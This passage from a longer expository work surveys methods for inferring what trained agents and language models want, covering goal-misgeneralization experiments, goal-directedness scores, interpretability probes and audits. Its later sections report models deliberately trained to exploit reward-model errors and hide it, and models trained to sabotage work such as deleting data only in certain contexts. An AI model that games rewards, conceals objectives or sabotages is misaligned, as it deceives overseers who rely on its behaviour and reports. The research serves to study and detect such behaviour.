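Weaker assumptions widen the range. Suppose the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The advantage of treatment 1 could then be as low as −0.55, and that of treatment 0 as low as −0.88, down from −0.8. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy goal. If its own idea of health agrees with the official measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure indicates health, the lower limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to the measure, both limits fall to −1, the worst possible value, and the data provide no information about either advantage.

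Behaviour can't reveal some of an AI's beliefs, even in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that its decision would have had the same value for a person if that person had belonged to a different group. When utility runs from 0 to 1, the AI's behaviour is consistent with any believed difference in a range of width 1, and that range always includes 0. Its behaviour therefore can't prove that it intends to be unfair, or that it believes it is close to fair. This result applies to one definition of fairness, which depends on what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. Observers can learn more about the AI's beliefs about average outcomes.

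The theorem about interventions also explains why the mouse's training record was of so little use. No training maze had the cheese away from the corner, so 100 per cent of cases were uncovered, and no decision could have enough sure successes to exclude another. The problem is still only underdetermination, because running the network once in a new maze would show what it does there.

### The question Levine leaves open

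Levine asks mathematicians to make these results practical. Richens and Everitt assume that the experimenter can learn the agent's exact responses from unlimited queries, but a real tester sees one action at a time, and that action may be partly random. One of Levine's open problems is to find how many experiments such a tester would need to learn the agent's causal model to a given accuracy, if the tester already knows the agent's utility. He suggests starting with problems that have only two variables.

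Another of Levine's problems concerns goals and resembles the case of the cheese and the corner. An agent in a one-dimensional world learns to imitate perfect play in which it collects a coin. The coin is at the right-hand end except in a fraction ε of training episodes, when its position is random. When ε is 0, "move right" and "go to the coin" fit the training data equally well. Levine asks for the probability, over the random starting weights, that the trained network moves right when the two rules disagree. The answer may depend on ε, the width of the network and the encoding of its input.

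Levine reports that mathematicians have proved that the behaviour a linear policy learns depends on how its inputs are encoded, not on its starting weights. For example, let d be the distance to the coin, negative if the coin is on the left, and let the policy move right when wd + b is above 0. In training, the coin is always one to four cells to the right. Long training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error, settles on the ratio of w to b that keeps wd + b furthest above 0 for the size of the weights. If engineers measure d in cells, the ratio is 1 to 1. A coin three cells to the left then gives −3 + 1 = −2, so the agent moves left towards it. If they measure d in units of ten cells, training distances run from 0.1 to 0.4 and the ratio is 0.1 to 1. The same coin then gives −0.03 + 1 = 0.97, so the agent moves right, away from it. Both agents were trained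 on the same episodes, with only the unit of length changed.

Nobody has proved a corresponding theorem for finite-width networks with a hidden layer. Levine writes that the problem is open for every value of ε, even for a network with only two hidden units.

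## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Even if observers can't prove which goal a system has, they can ask how much a proposed goal helps predict what the system does. This is Dennett's standard for having beliefs and desires, and researchers have since developed ways to score it. For example, a mouse that usually heads for the cheese gets a higher score for wanting cheese than one that wanders about.

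### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two families of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device explanation describes directly how the system responds to each input. An agent explanation attributes a goal to the system and predicts that it will mostly take the actions that best serve that goal.

Some systems are much better explained as devices, and others as agents with goals. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the claim that it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a description as a device takes a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at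 Go" is short. This standard does not require an agent to plan, since the network can play well by only reacting to the board, without searching ahead.

Let M_d be the probability that the device family as a whole gives to a system's observed actions, and M_g the probability that the agent family gives them. If the two families start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

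Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moved around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. In the device family, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, and the family has to learn what the device does in each one separately. When a situation first arises, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle then makes the same move every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. In the agent family, the triangle wants one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, apart from an unknown proportion of mistakes.

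The table gives each family's misfit, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the family assigned to the whole path. A lower misfit is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the family with the lower misfit by about 2.7.

| Path | Device misfit | Agent misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
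| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours the agent family by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path favours it by about 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that getting there is strong evidence of aiming for it. Circling favours the device family, because the same few situations recur and a simple rule soon predicts every move. Neither family predicts the random moves well, but the formula still gives the device family a probability of 92 per cent. A high probability for one family may mean only that the other predicts the behaviour even less well.

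The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. On one path, the triangle started towards one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent with a single fixed goal had a misfit of 92.1, against 64.5 for the device family, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals occasionally, its misfit fell to 30.3, and the triangle looked like an agent instead.

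The same method assigns probabilities to particular goals. After the triangle turned away from the first balloon, the method assigned a high probability to the green one only once the triangle entered a certain corridor, because its moves until then would also have served other goals. If the cheese and the corner start out equally probable as the mouse's goal, they remain equally probable after any number of its training mazes.

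### From prediction to a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a policy against one proposed goal at a time. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well that goal predicts the policy's decisions with how well random guessing does.

The investigator first chooses which variables count as decisions and which outcomes the proposed utility function depends on. For the mouse, these might be its moves and whether it gets the cheese. The investigator then works out how a creature with that goal would behave. Assuming perfect play would be too strict, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves each possible level of average utility. This assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how successfully it pursues that goal.

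In a single decision, such a policy takes the form that Cao and colleagues assumed for their agent. It chooses option d, after observing x, with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(d | x)), where Q is the expected utility of that option and β measures competence, from random choice at β = 0 upwards. For a series of decisions, Q also includes the later utility that an equally fallible agent could expect. The score is

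MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over what the real policy π does. The first logarithm measures how well the proposed goal predicts a decision, and the second measures how well a random guess does.

Suppose the mouse makes one choice between left and right, the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse goes right 90 per cent of the time. The best value of β makes the model go right 90 per cent of the time too. With logarithms to base 2, the model's average log probability is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.47. A random guess gives log(1/2), or −1. The score is therefore about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. MacDermott and colleagues work through an example in which the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which gives a score of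 0.28 bits.

"Be on the right" gets the same score as "get the cheese", because both goals predict the same choices. MEG thus measures how goal-directed the mouse is without showing which of the two goals it has. The scores differ if the experimenter puts the cheese on a random side each time. A mouse that follows the cheese 90 per cent of the time still scores 0.53 for "get the cheese", but it goes right only half the time, so its score for "be on the right" is 0.

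Scores can mislead when trials only partly separate two goals. If the cheese is on the right in 90 per cent of trials and the mouse always goes to it, the mouse scores 1 for cheese and 0.53 for being on the right. The second score comes entirely from the cheese usually being on the right, since the mouse has no inclination to go right when the cheese is on the left.

### What leaves the score unchanged

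Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, doesn't change MEG. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change an agent's choices either, but multiplying by −1 turns wanting cheese into wanting to avoid it. A mouse that always avoids cheese therefore scores as highly for wanting cheese as a mouse that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance would fix this.

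A policy that acts at random scores 0. If only one policy is optimal, it gets the maximum score, which is the sum of log n over all its decisions, where n is the number of available actions. A maze with ten left-or-right choices allows a score of up to 10 bits, so scores from mazes of different lengths are not directly comparable. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random, and a longer task can provide more evidence.

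They also prove that if decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate outcome, a policy scores at least as highly for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Suppose the mouse chooses between two rooms. Whatever it does next, its chance of later finding cheese is 0.8 if it chooses the first room and 0.3 if it chooses the second. A utility function that gives 0.8 to being in the first room and 0.3 to being in the second predicts the same choice as wanting the cheese.

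A system directed at an outcome next week will also appear directed at tomorrow's steps towards it, so an investigator can find evidence of a plan before it is complete. But the score can't distinguish the goal from the means unless an experimenter breaks the connection between them, for instance by moving the cheese to the other room.

An investigator with no particular goal in mind can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff, a goal region and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. They computed the best policy for a goal region of one square, then widened the region to two, three and four squares. The policy's score for the reward it was maximising fell from 37.8 to between 16 and 22, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for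 that reward.

The highest score the search found stayed between 32 and 36. Even with a wide goal region, the best policy headed for the nearest squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares therefore predicted the policy's behaviour better than the real reward did, although nobody had trained or designed the policy to prefer them. The search can also miss the best function. With one goal square, its highest score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the real reward.

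The choice of variables matters even more. If utility can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as expected from Shah's argument about twitching robots. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model by the text it outputs would therefore reveal little. Leaving out the actions prevents this, but the score may be misleadingly low if investigators also leave out the outcome the system cares about. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score does not show that the system lacks a goal.

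### Ability and effort

A mouse may score badly for wanting cheese because it is bad at mazes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this confusion by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with those abilities − random performance).

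Full use of its abilities gives a model a score of 1, even if it does not solve the task perfectly.

They gave language models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. Separately, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They used these errors to simulate the towers the model would build if it measured equally carefully in the main task.

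For example, a model that builds towers from two of four such blocks averages 15 cm if it picks at random and 17 cm if it always picks the tallest pair. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2. It gains 1.2 cm over random picking out of a possible 1.8, so its score is 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and could average only 16.2 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average.

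In a second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while 20 per cent of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even in tasks with at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers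 without doing so.

The scores did not depend only on ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than other models when they also had to choose the design, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, while telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it.

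It is less clear that a low score shows unwillingness, because a model might have trouble combining skills that it has separately. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. When they led the Gemini models through the subtasks in one long conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task, so the length of the conversation did not fully explain the low scores. But if a model also made little effort on the subtasks, it would seem less able than it was, and its score would be too high.

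Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing those aims effectively. The score measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so we can't tell from a low score what else the model may be pursuing.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal, then exposed them to competing objectives to test how well they kept to it. In the hardest setting, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). All the models drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the context got longer, which suggests that some of the drift was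 habit rather than a new goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

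Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, and 97.2 per cent of its moves were optimal, so "reach the goal square" predicted its behaviour very well. Yet it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistakes were moves towards the key. One goal can score highly even when the model has a weaker tendency to pursue something else, which an investigator may find only by looking at the errors. That tendency could be a desire for keys or a habit of collecting them. Arghal and colleagues argue for examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

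### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test these measures on cases where success does not depend on what the system does. In a maze without cheese, no route leads to cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible at getting it. They argue that a definition based on optimal behaviour would therefore count any agent as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

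MEG does not have this consequence, because a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. All policies then get the same expected utility, and the most random policy that achieves it chooses actions uniformly at random, so assuming the system has the goal predicts its behaviour no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in this maze, so every behaviour is equally directed at cheese. That is true, but only in the sense that every behaviour scores 0. The reply would matter if investigators divided each score by the highest possible score, because they would then be dividing zero by zero.

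The example is a stronger objection if MEG is supposed to measure wanting. A mouse might search every passage of the maze because it wants cheese and does not know that there is none. Its score is still 0, although it wants cheese as much as a salmon wants to reach a stream that has dried up. Defenders of MEG can reply that it is a measure of evidence, but it misses evidence here too, since a thorough search is some reason to think that the mouse is looking for something. An investigator could recover this evidence by scoring the mouse against the maze as the mouse believes it to be, but would need to know the mouse's beliefs.

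A stone is less of a problem than the mouse. Its only option is to stay where it is, so its highest possible score is log 1, which is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the result about goals a system cannot affect may already cover this case.

They are less sure about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. The mouse's moves do affect its path, so the theorem's condition may fail, depending on how the investigator draws the causal diagram. Either way, every policy scores 0 for reaching the black hole, because every policy leads there. If the investigator instead asks which side the mouse enters from, and it goes left 90 per cent of the time, its score for being on the left is 0.53. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on which outcomes the model distinguishes.

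They suggest that adjusting for ability might solve these puzzles, but the formula from Everitt and colleagues gives an undefined score in all three cases, because the best possible performance equals random performance and the denominator is 0. An undefined score is at least a clear sign that we can't learn anything about this goal from the task.

### Two mice

In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice can smell the same cheese and observe each other's decisions, and they move simultaneously. If each decision depends on the other, a causal diagram of the situation contains a loop, and the diagrams MEG relies on do not allow loops. If the mice are also competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that judgement depends on what it thinks the first mouse expects it to do. Game theorists have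 methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Treating each step separately removes part of the difficulty. Mice that move at the same instant can react only to each other's earlier moves, so their influence on each other forms a sequence instead of a loop. An investigator who knows how the second mouse behaves can then treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate a score as before.

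That score describes the first mouse only against this opponent. If the second mouse changes its strategy, the first may respond in ways that the earlier trials did not reveal. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore have a strong objection to using a score from one setting to predict behaviour among other adaptive agents. There may still be a fact about what each mouse wants, and they say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

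### Whether the score can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property of the system alone. They also doubt that anyone can list goals precisely enough to test.

MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this, since they say that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Orseau and colleagues call their own definition of agency relative. Once the variables, the utility function and the environment are fixed, however, everyone who calculates the score correctly will get the same result. Two investigators who disagree about whether mice have wants will both get 0.53 bits for the mouse that goes right 90 per cent of the time. They can also agree that one goal predicts its behaviour better than another in a given set of mazes. But the calculation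 gives them no reason to use those mazes, or to include one goal in the comparison and leave out another.

The choice of environment is the more serious limit for an operator. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations a policy meets, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that testing a system under deliberate changes to its environment, such as moving the cheese in the mouse example, might distinguish real goals from ones that merely correlate with them.

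Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if investigators state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would rather observe AI agents in realistic simulations, looking for patterns such as persistence without first deciding what the agents want. Investigators would still have to choose which patterns to look for and which situations to simulate. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for the agents.

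## Experiments on trained policies and their internal workings

To tell a want from a habit, Dickinson trains a rat to press a lever for a food and then changes how much the rat values that food. He and Adams, another psychologist, published an experiment with this design in 1981. Researchers can make similar changes with trained networks, and they can also examine or alter what happens inside them.

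### Making the food aversive

The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received a second kind for free. Adams and Dickinson then took the lever away and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, so that it came to dislike that kind. Finally, they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the food they had worked for than if they had come to dislike the free food.

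Withholding the food matters because even a rat pressing from habit alone would slow down once pressing produced something nasty. These rats never had that experience, so they must have combined what they knew about pressing with what they had since learned about the food. The comparison with free food shows that illness had not simply put them off pressing. Adams reported in 1982 that the effect depended on practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they had come to dislike the food, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing.

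A policy with fixed weights learns nothing during a test, so experimenters don't need to withhold its reward. Making the cheese less valuable to it is harder. Engineers could resume the mouse's training in a round room, where it loses a point for touching cheese, until it avoided cheese there. They would then fix its weights again and return it to mazes with the cheese in the top right corner. If it now kept away from the corner, its old route must have depended on a value for cheese that it used in both places. If it ran to the corner as before, it was either seeking the corner or following a habit, and a detour test would help decide which.

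The extra training might also damage the mouse's maze-running directly, since the same weights serve both tasks. To check this, engineers could give a second copy of the mouse the same extra training with a nut in place of the cheese. They could also test copies saved at different stages of the original training, to see whether long practice makes a policy less sensitive to changes in an outcome's value, as it did with the rats. The experiment is much simpler with a language agent, because a tester can tell it that the outcome has lost its value.

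### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues changed the surroundings instead of the value of the outcome. They trained fairly small networks on video games with a correct reward function, then tested them in settings where the intended goal and the alternatives would lead to different behavior. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. Other agents searched mazes for cheese in the top right corner, or for a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In another game, agents collected keys but earned points only for opening chests, which used up one key each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys.

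| Game | Change in the test | What the agent did | Goal this counts against | Goals still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin in a random place | Usually ran past it to the far end | Getting the coin | Reaching the end wall, moving right |
| CoinRun | End wall that the agent can pass through | Went through it all 114 times it got there | Reaching the end wall | Moving right, getting as far right as possible |
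| Maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner | Getting the cheese | Reaching the corner, moving up and right |
| Maze | Yellow gem and red line | Usually chose the gem (89 per cent of 102 trials) | Reaching a line of any colour | Reaching yellow things |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest | Opening chests as quickly as possible | Collecting keys, or opening chests while believing that every key is useful |

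The test with the passable wall resembles adding cells to the end of the corridor for an agent that always presses right. The test shows that the CoinRun agent was not trying to reach a particular place. "Moving right" is barely a goal, since there is no outcome at which the agent would stop.

The coin may still have influenced the agent, which missed it less often than a policy that could not see coins would have. *CoinRun* (2023), which trained a similar agent, suggests that such a small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

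Langosco and colleagues also examined the network's estimates of how much reward was still to come. These estimates come from a critic, which is trained alongside an actor that chooses moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the agent could pass through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going.

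The critic thus assigned high value to being at the wall, while the actor moved right. On an action-based theory, the actor's behaviour determines what the agent wants, because the critic no longer influences moves once training ends. Schroeder's theory ties wanting to the signal a system learns from, so it might give the critic more weight, since the algorithm uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. The two theories could therefore imply different wants for the same network.

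The game with keys comes closest to Adams and Dickinson's design, because half the keys in the test levels are no longer useful. The agent still fetched them, and sometimes spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Pursuing the pictures looks more like a response to the appearance of keys than a mistaken belief about how many it needed.

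*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why the training levels did not reveal whether an agent valued keys for their own sake. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, such an agent would collect keys slightly too early but would still open chests. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours for keys it could not use.

Attributing a preference for yellow requires more caution. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the experiment in simplified 5-by-5 mazes with no dead ends. It plots each agent's preference against its ability, because even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the two objects before time runs out. If investigators only record which object an agent reaches first, they may attribute a preference to an agent that reached that object by chance.

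When the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much more likely to go to it in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last 20 per cent of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. The maze agents, however, kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large, even though the exact corner was no longer a reliable guide. These results are a rough experimental counterpart to Levine's unsolved problem about a coin that is occasionally moved. They help engineers decide how to train the next policy, but they do not show what an existing one wants.

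Reward may not be necessary for changing which goal an agent pursues. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved. The agent received no information about reward in those levels, but it learned to pursue the coin.

Langosco and colleagues used artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid to test whether the comparison between agents and devices could tell a wrong goal from incompetence. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the misfit was 14.1 for the agent family and 30 for the device family. For paths that wandered until they happened to cross a memorised route, it was 72 for the agent family and 69 for the device family, and the probability of an agent was only about 7 per cent. The method can therefore separate the two kinds of failure in a simple case. Langosco and colleagues did not apply it to the video games, and they say the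 calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these maze networks, which has 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reached a fork where one way led to the cheese and the other to the top right corner.

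The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time using only three measurements: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when the number of steps was the same. This is odd for a mouse that weighs the effort of getting cheese, because cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. The result suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, as shard theory would predict. Alex Turner, who helped develop that theory, co-wrote the study, but the pattern was mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions.

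Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, whose activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Inspecting these by eye, they found eleven channels that were active at the cheese's position. This activity followed the cheese when it moved, which makes it less likely that the mouse ignored distant cheese because it had failed to register it. Behaviour alone could not have provided this evidence, since a mouse would walk past the cheese whether it hadn't noticed it or didn't want it.

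Mini and colleagues tested whether the network used these channels by replacing the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the replacement changed the mouse's most probable move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11 per cent. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly by carrying information about the cheese's position, though they also seem to carry some other information.

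When Mini and colleagues changed just one of 32,768 activations, setting it to 5.5 in one of the channels, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top right corner, and changing all eleven channels was only slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

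Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the edits could equally have given the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was. A false belief better explains one result. When they inserted activity from a maze with the cheese far from the top right corner, the mouse ignored the inserted position, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. If the channels set the mouse's destination, it should have gone wherever they indicated. The channels seem to represent where the cheese is, and something later in the network determines whether the mouse pursues it.

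These are early results on small networks that solve one kind of task. Researchers have since found signs of planning in other networks (Bush et al., 2025; Taufeeque et al., 2025) and have tried similar methods on language models.

### A map inside a language model

In a February 2026 study, Arghal and colleagues showed that the language model GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a useless key. They also looked for a map of the grid inside the model. They compared its moves with those of an optimal policy and trained probes on the model's internal activity, as other researchers had done with the Othello network. Each probe took this activity and a pair of coordinates as input, and classified the square at those coordinates as containing the goal, the model's own position, a wall or nothing.

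The best probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the goal and the model's position less than two squares from their true locations, but it was poor at locating walls. On grids where the best probe reached 76 per cent, a simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations reached 39 per cent. The activations seem to contain rough information about the grid, but extracting it well takes a more complex probe.

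Arghal and colleagues used the decoded map to apply something close to Stalnaker's formula, in which an action's merit depends on where it would lead if the agent's beliefs were true. They computed the best moves on that map and compared them with the model's moves. About 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been right on the map. In many of these cases, the model may therefore have been trying to reach the goal square while being wrong about where things were.

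Some of that agreement could be due to chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, with averages of about 87 and 83 per cent across grid sizes. If the map accurately captured what the model believed, it should have predicted the moves at least as well. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single most likely position discards the model's uncertainty. Allowing several possible positions for the goal and the model improved the match, but it also makes more moves count as correct.

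They also tried to decode the model's plan. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The best decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. They made the decoder output all the moves at once so that it could not infer later moves from its own earlier predictions. The results are reasonable evidence of a rough plan, but the same plan could serve many different desires.

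Successful probing does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in single layers at the points where they had trained the probes, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or immediately before it answers. In the maze network, by contrast, editing one layer was often enough to redirect the mouse.

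Attributing wants to a model still depends heavily on its behaviour, as a test with a useless key shows. When two equally short routes led to the goal square and one passed through the key, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their map probe would not settle whether the model wanted the key, because the probe's labels only describe what is at each location.

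### A model with a known objective

Methods for finding goals would be easier to evaluate if researchers already knew what a system wanted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried to create a system with a known goal from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They define a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide range of situations, including ones that were not in its training.

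Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements of which answers are good. Marks and colleagues trained Claude on invented articles and reports describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate in them. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them and trained it to conceal what it was doing.

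A model trained in this way might have learned only 47 habits, or it might have come to want high scores from reward models. This is another case where training alone cannot distinguish between the possibilities. Marks and colleagues distinguished between them using five mistakes that they had never rewarded the model for exploiting. The model exploited those too, far more often than before the reward training.

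In a second test, the researchers gave the model news articles, one of which described a new preference of reward models, such as one for blocks of code. When asked about an unrelated article, the model sometimes added a pointless block of code to its answer. It was less likely to act on articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, so suggestibility alone does not explain its behavior.

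This experiment is a good test of Smith's account of wanting. The experimenters changed only what the model had read about ways to please a reward model, and its behaviour changed to match. The reverse test would be close to Adams and Dickinson's. The model would read that engineers had corrected the reward models and that adding chocolate no longer raised scores. It should then leave out the chocolate if it wanted high scores, but keep adding it if it was acting from habit.

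Four teams who did not know about the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it questions, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

The fastest researcher succeeded in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into many features that people can try to interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and looked at which features became active. One of them was also active on the invented documents about reward models, which led the researcher to them. A team that did not use the tool found the documents in six hours, partly by writing the start of the model's answers in words that prompted it to reveal secrets.

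Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence would have ranked one of the documents 20th. That search does not use the model's internals, so the fast result was weaker evidence for the value of internal methods than it first seemed. However, the autoencoder succeeded in some cases where the search failed. For example, a feature connected with the mistakes was active when the model had put chocolate in a recipe, even though the recipe did not mention reward models. The same kind of feature was active on over 90 per cent of the markers that prompt the model to begin an answer.

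The audit was also easier than a real one would be, because the training documents described the objective openly. If a model developed an unwanted objective by itself, auditors might have no such documents to find.

Others have extended the exercise. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a version of the model that anyone can study, and *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Anthropic later ran a blind audit of five models. It had trained three of them to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data. These three misbehaved when used inside the company but generally not elsewhere, so the auditors had to find the context that triggered the sabotage. The other two models were harmless, so the audit could test for false alarms as well as missed saboteurs.

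### Telling a want from a belief

A probe can learn only what its labels describe. A probe for the position of cheese could work equally well on a mouse trained to reach cheese and on one trained to avoid it, because both must track where the cheese is.

A want should show up in how a mouse uses that position. Suppose an experimenter altered part of the cheese-seeking mouse's network and the mouse then avoided cheese, while a probe still gave the right position and the mouse could still find its way to other targets. This would be good evidence that the experimenter had changed a want and left the relevant beliefs alone. If a network has combined the want and the beliefs in a single learned value, as with the learned value of 5, it may have no such part.

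The models that Marks and colleagues trained allow a similar comparison. After training on the invented documents, Claude knew about the mistakes but showed little tendency to exploit them. After the reward training that followed, it still knew about them and did exploit them. A feature equally active in both versions would probably reflect the knowledge, while one that appeared only in the later version would be a better candidate for the desire. However, the reward training may have changed other things too.

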